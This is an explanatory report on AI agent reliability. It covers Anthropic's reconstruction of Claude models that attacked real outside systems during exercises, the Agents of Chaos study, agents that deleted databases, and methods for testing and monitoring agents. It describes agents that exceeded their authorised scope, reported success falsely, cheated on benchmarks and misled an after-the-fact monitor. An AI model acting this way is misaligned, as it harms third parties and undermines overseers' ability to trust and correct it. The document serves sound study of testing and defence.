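In September 2026, Anthropic published a much fuller reconstruction of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were tests, not deployments, but the outside systems were real. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No prompt listed the systems it was allowed to attack. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

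Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model wrote that the repository's defences looked like those on the real internet. In its next thought, it wrote that uploading to the real repository would be a real attack and unacceptable, but that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Afterwards, it treated even strong signs that the internet was real as features of an elaborate simulation. For example, when security companies' scanners installed the package, it described them as scripted parts of the exercise.

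To find out whether the evidence was too weak, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1% as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the agent. But when the agent did say whether a result was real or simulated, it almost always said simulated.

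Anthropic also cut the transcript off at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had decided on the upload, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and almost to zero after the scaffold first compacted the context, although the evidence that the internet was real had kept growing. After a second compaction, the share rose to about 40%. The answers seem to have depended heavily on which parts of its history the model could see.

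The clearest sign of a loop failure comes from reruns in which Anthropic inserted a reminder into the transcript that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the context, in 55% when one of the model's own turns followed it, and in 40% when three did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it analysed in depth. The test doesn't separate the effect of the agent's own actions from the effect of having more text after the instruction. In either case, an instruction that works when a designer tests it alone may fail a few steps later.

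Stronger evidence that the system was real changed the model's writing more than its actions. Adding such evidence just before the model committed to the upload raised the share of reruns in which it mentioned that the system might be real, from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, but the model still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

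The other three models failed in different ways. An internal research model lost its target machine when the test environment shut it down after 24 hours. The model used about 50,000 tokens examining whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was inside a sealed replica, and broke into neighbouring systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but in reruns from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic offered it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, in every rerun it gave up within four turns of losing its target.

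Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission, because the company was reachable from the exercise and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. A record showing that the company was long established made no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of reruns in which the model accessed the site from about 69% to 23%, and in nearly all of the remaining cases it only read data.

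An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it kept looking for the hidden information and ended up in a third party's machine.

Isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented these incidents, as Anthropic acknowledges. Monitors would have caught some of them. The automatic check that Anthropic's coding agent uses would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked like a normal exercise.

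A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. With the model's thoughts removed, the monitor flagged about half. But removing thoughts wouldn't help in every case, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if the model hadn't written down the harm it noticed.

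### Two weeks with live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents that ran continuously on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, stored files and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them. The scaffold could wake an agent every 30 minutes or at set times, but this often failed. People started most of the agents' actions, so the agents were less autonomous than the design suggests.

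The study of conversational loops began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner shut one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to cause a real loop. One told an agent called Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed, and Ash sensibly stopped after about three minutes.

They next told Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported "Setup Complete!" When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly warned of wasted resources but left both scripts running. Its report suggested that the task was finished, but a list of the machine's running processes would have shown that the scripts were still active.

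In another attempt, an agent called Flux mistook its own earlier chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes. This is a clear failure of interleaving, because the agent's own output returned to it as an observation.

The longest exchange began when a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. The instruction plainly had no end point, and they continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. That total is small, since Anthropic's research model used almost as many on one deliberation.

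Nobody had asked the two agents to design a protocol for coordinating with each other, or asked Flux to schedule a job that would check for new messages indefinitely. Because the messages kept changing, the exchange wasn't strictly a loop failure, and a detector for repeated tool calls would probably have missed it.

Ash also reported work it hadn't done. Someone other than its owner asked it to delete an email containing a fictional password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after repeated requests it reset its local email setup, with that person's approval, and claimed the secret was gone. The owner could still see the email on the provider's website. In a later dispute, Ash removed researchers' names from its memory files and said the record was gone, although its current context still contained the whole conversation.

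### Configuration errors and loop failures

Most of these cases combine a flaw that inspection could have revealed with behaviour that appeared only during the run.

| Case | Flaw in the set-up | What the run added |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | One database for development and live data; no enforced freeze | A destructive command after an empty result |
| Operator | Access to saved cards; approval apparently left to the model | A search that became a purchase |
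| Claude Mythos 5 | Open internet connection; no list of permitted systems | An early conclusion that shaped how the model read later evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Open internet connection; broken command for giving up | The accidental loss of the target and a search for other routes |
| Ash's email | No tool for deleting emails | A reset of the email set-up and a false report of success |

An agent's set-up strongly affects how much damage it can do. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, which looks mainly like a failure of permissions. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and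 that backups saved only part of the data.

Some losses happen too fast for a person to intervene. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, Mallett (2026) describes an agent in the coding tool Cursor that erased a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a developer who reportedly lost 48,000 files to Claude Code in 103 seconds.

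Correcting the set-up would limit the damage but not remove the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model was deliberately given internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain those actions.

The evidence for a loop failure is strongest for Mythos 5, because Anthropic kept the model the same and varied the history before the model's decision. Opus 4.7 might have made the same mistake about permission if it had received all the facts in a single prompt. The published accounts of the Replit and Operator failures include neither a full transcript nor any reruns, so readers can't tell whether the loop caused those failures.

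### Explanations after the event

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin asked Replit's agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a code freeze. The agent said it had and listed its offences. It said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when prompted, rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100.

A model writes such an answer after the event, using the conversation and the question. It has learned from human writing, in which panic is a common excuse. The word "panic" is therefore not evidence that anything resembling panic led to the command.

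The press repeated some of the agent's other statements. Analytics India Magazine reported as fact the agent's claim that the deletion could not be reversed. The counts of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies also appear in the agent's confession, so they may not come from an independent check.

The models' accounts of their actions varied with the wording of Anthropic's follow-up questions. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. Opus 4.7 said it had authorisation in 75% of its answers. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not. That question strongly hinted at the right answer, so the concession is weak evidence of what the model had considered during the attack.

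Anthropic at first relied too much on what its models said. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had regularly called the internet a simulation. The September assessment withdrew that interpretation and said the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

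An agent's explanation of its actions can still suggest an experiment. Opus 4.7's answers implied that its actions depended on whether it thought it had permission, and the reruns supported this. Thoughts written during a run are usually more informative than explanations given afterward, but they also need to be tested by experiment.

### What incident reports leave uncounted

A single documented case can show that a failure happens, and a good reconstruction can show how. Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Estimating a rate from these cases would also require knowing how many agents did similar work without causing damage.

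Anthropic's investigation is a partial exception because it reports how many transcripts the company searched. The first search covered about 141,000 and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But a failure that is very rare across all runs can still be the usual outcome when the conditions for it arise. Most of the exercises presumably had a working target, which gave the model little reason to look elsewhere. When Anthropic replayed the research model's deliberation about whether the internet was real, the model reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of reruns.

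The number of known incidents depends on who looks for them. The first search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only after it began gathering material for outside investigators. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Two of the affected organisations hadn't detected the activity until Anthropic contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Smaller failures, such as ordering slightly the wrong part, probably escape notice far more often.

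Except where the law requires a report, companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its analysis of that run, but they can't repeat its search for other runs. Outside reviewers can face limits too. The research organisation METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns a different subject, that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI told the Post that missing confirmations happened "occasionally", so it evidently knew of more than one, but its statement gave no figure.

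## What testing before deployment can establish

A developer can look for many of these failures before release. The usual first step is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that yields a single success rate. If an agent scores 90% after one run of each task, the developer can't tell whether it always completes the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, or has a 90% chance of completing each one. In the first case, the developer can find the tasks the agent fails and avoid assigning them to it, but in the second, the agent can fail on any task.

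### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of $k$ separate runs. In this benchmark, the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline while a language model plays the customer. Software then compares the final database with the state it should be in. On the shop tasks, leading agents of 2024 had a pass^8 below 25%.

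If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, equals $p^k$. With $p = 0.9$, pass^8 is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. A benchmark's pass^k is the average over its tasks, so an agent with a 90% chance on every task has a pass^8 of about 43%, while one that always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always passes the rest has a pass^8 of 90%.

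Many benchmarks also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. That suits work where someone can try several times and keep the best result, such as code with good automatic tests, but an agent that places orders can't choose its best attempt. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores were two to three times as high when one success in three runs was enough as when all three runs had to succeed.

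The gap between occasional and consistent success varies greatly between models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% in all 20 runs (its pass^20). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of its runs and solved 46.9% of the tasks in all 20. If its chance of success had been 58.3% on every task, that last figure would have been about 0.002%, so its successes must have been concentrated in tasks it could solve reliably.

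These pass^20 figures are slightly too high. The paper raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task solved in 19 of 20 runs still scores 36%. For GPT-5.2 this gives 11.8%, but the agent succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

*WRIT* (2026) gives the standard estimate for a task with $c$ successes in $n$ runs, which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure:

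$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This estimate is right on average but very noisy when $n$ is close to $k$. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs has no failures, so the estimated pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 17% of the time. With ten runs, the estimate can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%.

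A single run can also overstate how reliably an agent passes a task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them passed every time. When the researchers repeated tasks, scores tended to fall on those with a recorded pass and rise on those with a recorded failure. These changes nearly cancelled out in the overall average, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed them.

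### More runs or more tasks

Repeating a task shows whether the agent is consistent on it. It does little to show how the agent will do on other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. Let $\rho$ be the agent's true success rate on a task, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of $\rho$ between tasks. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each, the average score $\bar p$ has variance

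$$\text{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

Repeating each task reduces only the error from variation between runs, not the error from the choice of tasks. If an agent's success rate averages 80% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between tasks, one run on each of 50 tasks estimates that average with a standard error of 5.7 points. Ten runs on each task reduce the error only to 4.4 points, while 500 different tasks run once each reduce it to 1.8. A developer needs repeated runs to measure consistency and more tasks to measure average success.

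The calculation assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the agent will receive, as Milletarì and Kundu point out. If the tester chose unusually easy tasks, more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting its error.

### Four parts of reliability

Repeated success is one part of what users mean by a reliable agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, and measures them with twelve metrics.

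| Part | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How far repeated runs agree in outcome, in the mix and order of actions, and in cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changes of data format and rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher on tasks it gets right |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the worst violation is |

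Outcome consistency is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of a task's runs that succeed.

A task with success rate $p$ scores $(2p-1)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$. Two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the score is one minus twice the chance of disagreement. The score is 0.64 at $p = 0.9$, where two runs disagree 18% of the time, and 0 at $p = 0.5$, where they disagree 50% of the time.

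A success rate of 0.1 also gives a consistency score of 0.64, because an agent that usually fails is as consistent as one that succeeds equally often. An agent can therefore become less consistent as it improves. If it goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA's 165 questions, which the agents attempted in a ReAct-style loop, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier work had found errors in 24 of them. The agents attempted each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it.

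Reliability rose much less than accuracy. In the same team's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* at Princeton University, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% across the agents, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability score is an average of consistency, robustness and predictability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable.

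Agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* profile reports that GPT-5.2 succeeded in 60.3% of runs and had an outcome consistency of 0.795. With five runs per task, that consistency score means about one in eight pairs of runs on the same task ended differently. The agent's confidence was higher for a success than for a failure in only 57% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, so a developer could hardly rely on it to flag its own failures.

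### Objections to the reliability scores

The comparison between reliability and accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two scales behave differently. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and had little room to rise, since it can't exceed 1 and all 15 agents scored between 0.84 and 0.99. An agent can also score high on consistency by failing regularly. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent answered 12.9% of questions correctly but shared the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, for this reason. The individual metrics are therefore more informative than the overall score.

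The near-perfect scores for tool faults deserve particular caution because the test may have been mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, but in the published pseudocode the software retries a failed call up to three times before passing the error to the agent, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, only $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 10.5\%$ of the faults would have reached the agent, affecting about 2% of all calls. AgentRobustBench, which always showed the agent an error after its first call, found an average loss of about 30 points.

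The rewording test has the opposite problem, since a new wording can change the task. In one published example, the traveller originally says they will have three checked bags. In the reworded version, the traveller mentions three bags in total ("have a few bags with me") but no longer says that all of them are checked. The main results used a different style of rewording, so this example doesn't show that those requests also lost information.

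A signed review on PREreview, a site for preprint reviews, raises further objections to the preprint. Equal weights may not suit a particular use, since a bank would care more about rule violations than about varying costs. The predictability scores rely on the agent's stated confidence, and the safety scores rely on a model judge of unknown accuracy. Some metrics may also overlap, so the total would count the same property twice. Rabanser and colleagues partly address this criticism by reporting safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

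The preprint also had a mistake in its formula for outcome consistency, which gave zero to any task with mixed results. The published version uses the formula above, which is still coarse with five runs. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing a task, it can't pass exactly half of five runs, and the task scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that their metrics could have identified the weaknesses behind the Replit and Operator incidents before release. That is plausible only if the tests had included conditions like those in the incidents. For example, testing an agent with reworded airline requests would not have revealed that it runs a destructive command after an empty database query during a code freeze.

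### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a tester completes $n$ independent runs and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were $r$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. An office that uses the agent to place 10,000 orders a year could still have about 100 bad ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

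Anthropic's first search for attacks on real systems found them in about one run in 23,500. A test of 300 such runs would have had a 1.3% chance of including at least one attack, and ruling out that rate would take about 70,000 runs without an attack. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No one could establish a rate that low for an agent by counting failure-free runs.

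The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which they aren't if the tester repeats the same few tasks. Ten clean runs on each of 30 tasks make 300 runs, but if a failure depends on the task, the tester has checked only 30 cases. The upper limit on the share of tasks that trigger the failure is then about 10%. If 5% of real tasks trigger it every time, a random sample of 30 tasks has a 21% chance of containing none of them, however often the tester repeats each one.

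A clean test record is also evidence only about conditions like those tested. Suppose one order in a thousand is for a part the catalogue doesn't list, and the agent then buys the wrong part half the time. 300 ordinary test runs have a 74% chance of never including such an order. A tester who creates the situation 20 times has about one chance in a million of missing the failure.

The main advantage of fault injection over running more tests is that it can reveal a severe weakness that ordinary runs would almost certainly miss. It doesn't give the failure rate in use, which also depends on how often the injected fault occurs there.

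### What the scorer examines

A test can expose a failure only if the scorer checks something the failure would affect. Checking the final answer is easy and works well for questions with one short answer, such as those in GAIA. It is a poor way to score an agent that acts on its environment, because the agent may report a change it never made.

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) scored agents on the changes they made to a service's contents. They gave agents 224 tasks in copies of four office services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar). Software compares each service's contents before and after a run and lists everything the agent added, deleted or modified. An agent passes only if it made all the required changes and no others. The test ignores changes to some fields, such as timestamps.

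In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect research files in a Box "hub". It had no documentation, tried a different Box feature, got empty replies and then reported success. A scorer that relied only on the final message might have passed the run, but the comparison of states showed that no hub existed.

Other benchmarks besides Agent-Diff check for side effects. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) reports that the 2024 benchmark AppWorld also tests for unintended changes, and that ToolSandbox checks for intermediate milestones and forbidden events. Checking for forbidden events can catch harm that leaves the final state unchanged. For example, an agent that reads a confidential file, or deletes a record and then restores it, produces no difference between the two snapshots.

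To catch such behaviour, a scorer has to examine the trajectory. It can compare the trajectory with a reference solution, but this penalises agents that find another valid route. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with TRACE, a method that needs no reference solution. TRACE stores each action, its input and its result in an *evidence bank*, written $\mathcal{E}_t$ after step $t$. A language model then judges three things.

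For *efficiency*, the judge picks out the smallest set of stored results that supports the final answer, $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$, and divides its size by that of the whole bank:

$$\text{Eff} = \frac{|\mathcal{E}_{\min}|}{|\mathcal{E}_n|}$$

A thought counts as a *hallucination* if earlier results don't support it. *Adaptivity* is whether the agent acknowledges a failed tool and tries a sensible alternative.

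TRACE would probably flag the coffee-filter agent's thought that an F-30 should fit a K200, since nothing in the evidence bank supports it. But TRACE treats the tools' replies as facts, so if the catalogue wrongly listed the F-30 as suitable, the same thought would count as well supported. The hallucination label also covers correct knowledge from the model's training, and the efficiency score penalises a reasonable search that finds nothing useful.

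Kim and colleagues tested the judges on trajectories into which they had inserted flaws. The evidence bank raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in labelling hallucinations from 89.7% to 95.2%, and in labelling unnecessary steps from 86.1% to 94.6%. On a second dataset, it did not improve the model's judgement of unnecessary steps. Inserted flaws may be easier to recognise than natural ones. The hallucination score requires access to the agent's thoughts, which a developer may not have.

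The table shows what each kind of scoring could find in runs of the coffee-filter agent, assuming a competent judge.

| What the agent does | Final message | Change in state | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders an F-30 on a guess and reports that the filter is on its way | Missed | Found | Found, if the guess is visible |
| Orders the right filter twice after a timeout | Missed | Found | Found |
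| Orders the right filter but reports the wrong price | Found | Missed | Found |
| Reads unrelated confidential entries in the register | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Guesses the part number and happens to be right | Missed | Missed | Found, if the guess is visible |
| Orders an F-30 because the catalogue wrongly recommends it | Missed | Found | Missed |

Trajectory scoring finds the most kinds of failure, but it depends on a model judge, the least reliable instrument. It makes sense to decide whether a run passed by the change in state, check the final message against that change, and use the trajectory for failures that leave no other trace. Pysklo and colleagues similarly scored runs by state, then had a model label 4,032 transcripts to study the errors. Runs tended to score higher when the agent looked up the correct value after an error, and tended to fail when it repeated the same call.

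### How a test differs from use

Simulated tools make tests safe and repeatable, but they are most accurate for the requests the tester expected. Pysklo and colleagues aimed to make their copies respond like the real services only to the requests their tasks required. An agent that has gone wrong is more likely to send an unexpected request, and its next step then depends on a reply that nobody has compared with the real service's.

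Tests are also much shorter than many real runs. The Agent-Diff tasks need 5.3 calls on average and 24 at most, and the scaffold stops an agent after 40 turns or eight minutes. The Claude models that attacked real systems had been running for 10 to 34 hours. A short test may end before the scaffold compacts the context, in which case it can't show whether the agent still follows an instruction that the summary left out.

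An agent may also pass a test by cheating. A Princeton University team found that its GAIA agents had access to a directory containing the correct answers, and that the file paths contained the benchmark's name. Some agents went straight to websites hosting copies of the test. The team closed these loopholes before publishing its final results.

A model can recognise a test from clues such as the benchmark's name. If it behaves better when it does, the results overstate how well it will behave in use. To check for this, a tester has to run the same task with and without the clues and compare the model's actions.

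A model can also mistake real use for a test. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after classifying them as simulated. Such a model might behave better in a realistic test than in an obvious one, so it is worth checking whether realism improves behaviour as well as whether it worsens it.

### A test plan for one agent

Before any run, the developer of the coffee-filter agent needs to define what counts as a failure and the conditions the agent will work under. Pan and colleagues consider both necessary for a claim of reliability, along with documented evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends fixing the minimum acceptable results in advance and keeping the metrics separate, so that a good score on one can't hide a bad score on another.

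Here, a failure is any order that the user didn't ask for or that doesn't fit the machine, exceeds the spending limit or duplicates an earlier one. A false or incomplete report to the user also counts. A needless question counts too, because otherwise an agent that always asked for help would pass most of the tests. The conditions are one supplier, one office and sessions of up to 60 orders.

The developer first checks the code for a missing step limit, since this doesn't require running the agent. The developer then tests the agent on copies of the register, the catalogue and the order tool, with realistic names and prices.

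| Test | Set-up | Runs | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary orders | Different requests, with all tools working | 300 | Wrong parts, overspending, needless questions |
| Repeats | 30 of those requests, ten times each | 300 | Success that depends on luck |
| No match | The catalogue offers only similar parts | 60 | Guessing instead of asking |
| Lost confirmation | The order tool records the order, then times out | 60 | Duplicate orders |
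| Wrong entry | The register returns another machine's entry, with the wrong floor visible in it | 60 | Acting on a false result without checking it |
| Planted text | Product descriptions contain instructions or imitation reasoning | 60 | Obeying a third party |
| Broken tool | The order tool rejects every call | 60 | Claiming success or leaving out the obstacle |
| Earlier guess | The user asks for a maintenance-log entry after two histories, only one of which contains the guess that an F-30 fits | 60 pairs | Treating its own guess as a fact |
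| Long session | 60 orders, with the spending limit stated only at the start and at least one compaction | 20 | Loops and lost instructions |
| Obvious test | The "no match" and "broken tool" cases again, with plainly fake names | 120 | Behaviour that depends on recognising a test |

Software compares the orders and the log before and after every run, then checks the agent's final message against what changed. A person reads the transcript of every failure and a sample of the successes, looking for lucky guesses and for entries the agent read without reason. Long sessions also need a count of repeated calls that returned nothing new, because an agent can waste half its steps and still place the right orders.

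The 60 runs in each of the middle rows should use 60 different machines or products. If none of them fails, the failure rate under that condition is probably below 5%. If the supplier's records show that 2% of searches find no match, the limit for wrong orders from this cause is 5% of 2%, or 0.1% of all orders. Supporting the same limit with ordinary runs would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. The 60 runs are enough only if the 2% figure is right and the artificial cases resemble the real ones.

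The "earlier guess" test is the only one that isolates the effect of interleaving. The agent gets an extra tool for writing to the log and is run on two histories, one with the guess and one without. The tool results and final request are the same in both, so any difference in the log entries must come from the guess. If the agent wrongly records that the K200 takes an F-30 in 20 of 60 runs with the guess and 2 of 60 without it, its own earlier text is causing most of the errors. If the developer can't edit a model's thoughts, the guess has to go in an ordinary message from the agent instead.

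Agents that act alone should have to meet stricter test requirements than those whose work a person reviews, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend. If someone approves each purchase, an occasional wrong part may be tolerable. If the agent spends money unattended, the developer might require that it place no duplicate orders in the "lost confirmation" test. To prevent duplicates, the developer could give each request a number and have the order tool reject a second order with the same number.

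Any such fix changes the agent that the developer tested. Pan and colleagues advise documenting every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it could affect. After adding a rule to the order tool, the developer should repeat the "ordinary orders", "lost confirmation" and "broken tool" tests, because the agent will now see a rejection message it has never had to handle. The developer should repeat all ten tests after switching to a new model.

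## What to check after deployment

A test result describes one combination of model, prompt, tools, data and users, and all of these change once an agent is live. A supplier can reword its catalogue replies, the office can buy a new machine, and users can make requests that nobody tested. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* therefore treats test evidence as expired once the model, the data or the tools change.

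Upgrading to a better model can also make a working agent worse. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 deployed systems. Some teams kept old models running beside newer ones because their prompts and scaffolds depended on the old models' behavior, and an upgrade could break the workflow.

A live agent also changes its own future inputs. If the coffee-filter agent writes in the maintenance log that the K200 takes an F-30, a later run may treat that entry as fact. A test that resets the environment after every run can't reveal this failure.

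The table lists the main safeguards in the order an operator would meet them.

| Measure | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run without real effects | Wrong actions, before they do harm | Failures that depend on what the action would have caused | Doing the work twice |
| Staged release | Failures that ordinary use brings out quickly | Failures too rare for a small group of users | Delay |
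| Limits on steps, time and spending | Runs that would never end | Harm early in a run | Some slow successes |
| Stuck detector | Identical repeated steps | Useless steps that keep changing | Interrupting an agent that is rightly waiting |
| Check before an action | Calls that break a rule or assume something false | Permitted calls that are the wrong choice | Writing and updating the rules |
| Human confirmation | Harm that the approver recognises | Harm that the approver waves through | Attention and waiting |
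| Complete log | Mismatches between the agent's report and the tools' records | Reasoning that the model's provider hides | Storage and privacy |
| Transcript review | Failures with visible evidence | Most rare failures | Reading time |
| Regression test | The return of a known failure | New failures | Upkeep |

### Trial runs and staged release

In a *shadow run*, the agent handles real requests, but its order tool records orders without placing them. A person places the real orders, and the operator compares the two sets of orders. This would expose an F-30 ordered for a K200 before anyone paid for it. But the order tool still has to return something, so every later step depends on an invented confirmation. If the supplier would have rejected the order, the shadow run won't show how the agent would have reacted.

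A simpler safeguard is to give agents read-only access. One team in the study by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues had agents investigate faults in live systems and write bug reports for engineers, without permission to change anything. Teams also described releasing agents to their own staff first, because mistakes do less harm there and experts are nearby. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems.

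A rare failure can easily go unseen in a small first release. If the new agent handles 100 runs a day for a week, a failure that affects one run in 1,000 has only about a 50% chance of appearing. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 runs, or a month at the same pace.

Staged release can reveal failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited staff use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but a benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model had read both instructions and wrongly followed the benchmark's.

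OpenAI paused access after several such incidents. It turned them into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the missed ones low severity. That judgement may be generous, since one missed action was an attempt to end every process the model had permission to end, which failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious problem of this kind in the following weeks.

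OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's current procedure into three stages: research, staff use and public release. The model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Before staff can use a model outside isolation, the company tests it for specific failures and replays recorded Codex work sessions to see how it tends to behave. Staff use gives the model access to the internet, internal messages and source code, which OpenAI considers a major change in risk. Before public release, the company runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and re-examines the alerts that monitors raised during staff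 use.

### Limits, stops and stuck detectors

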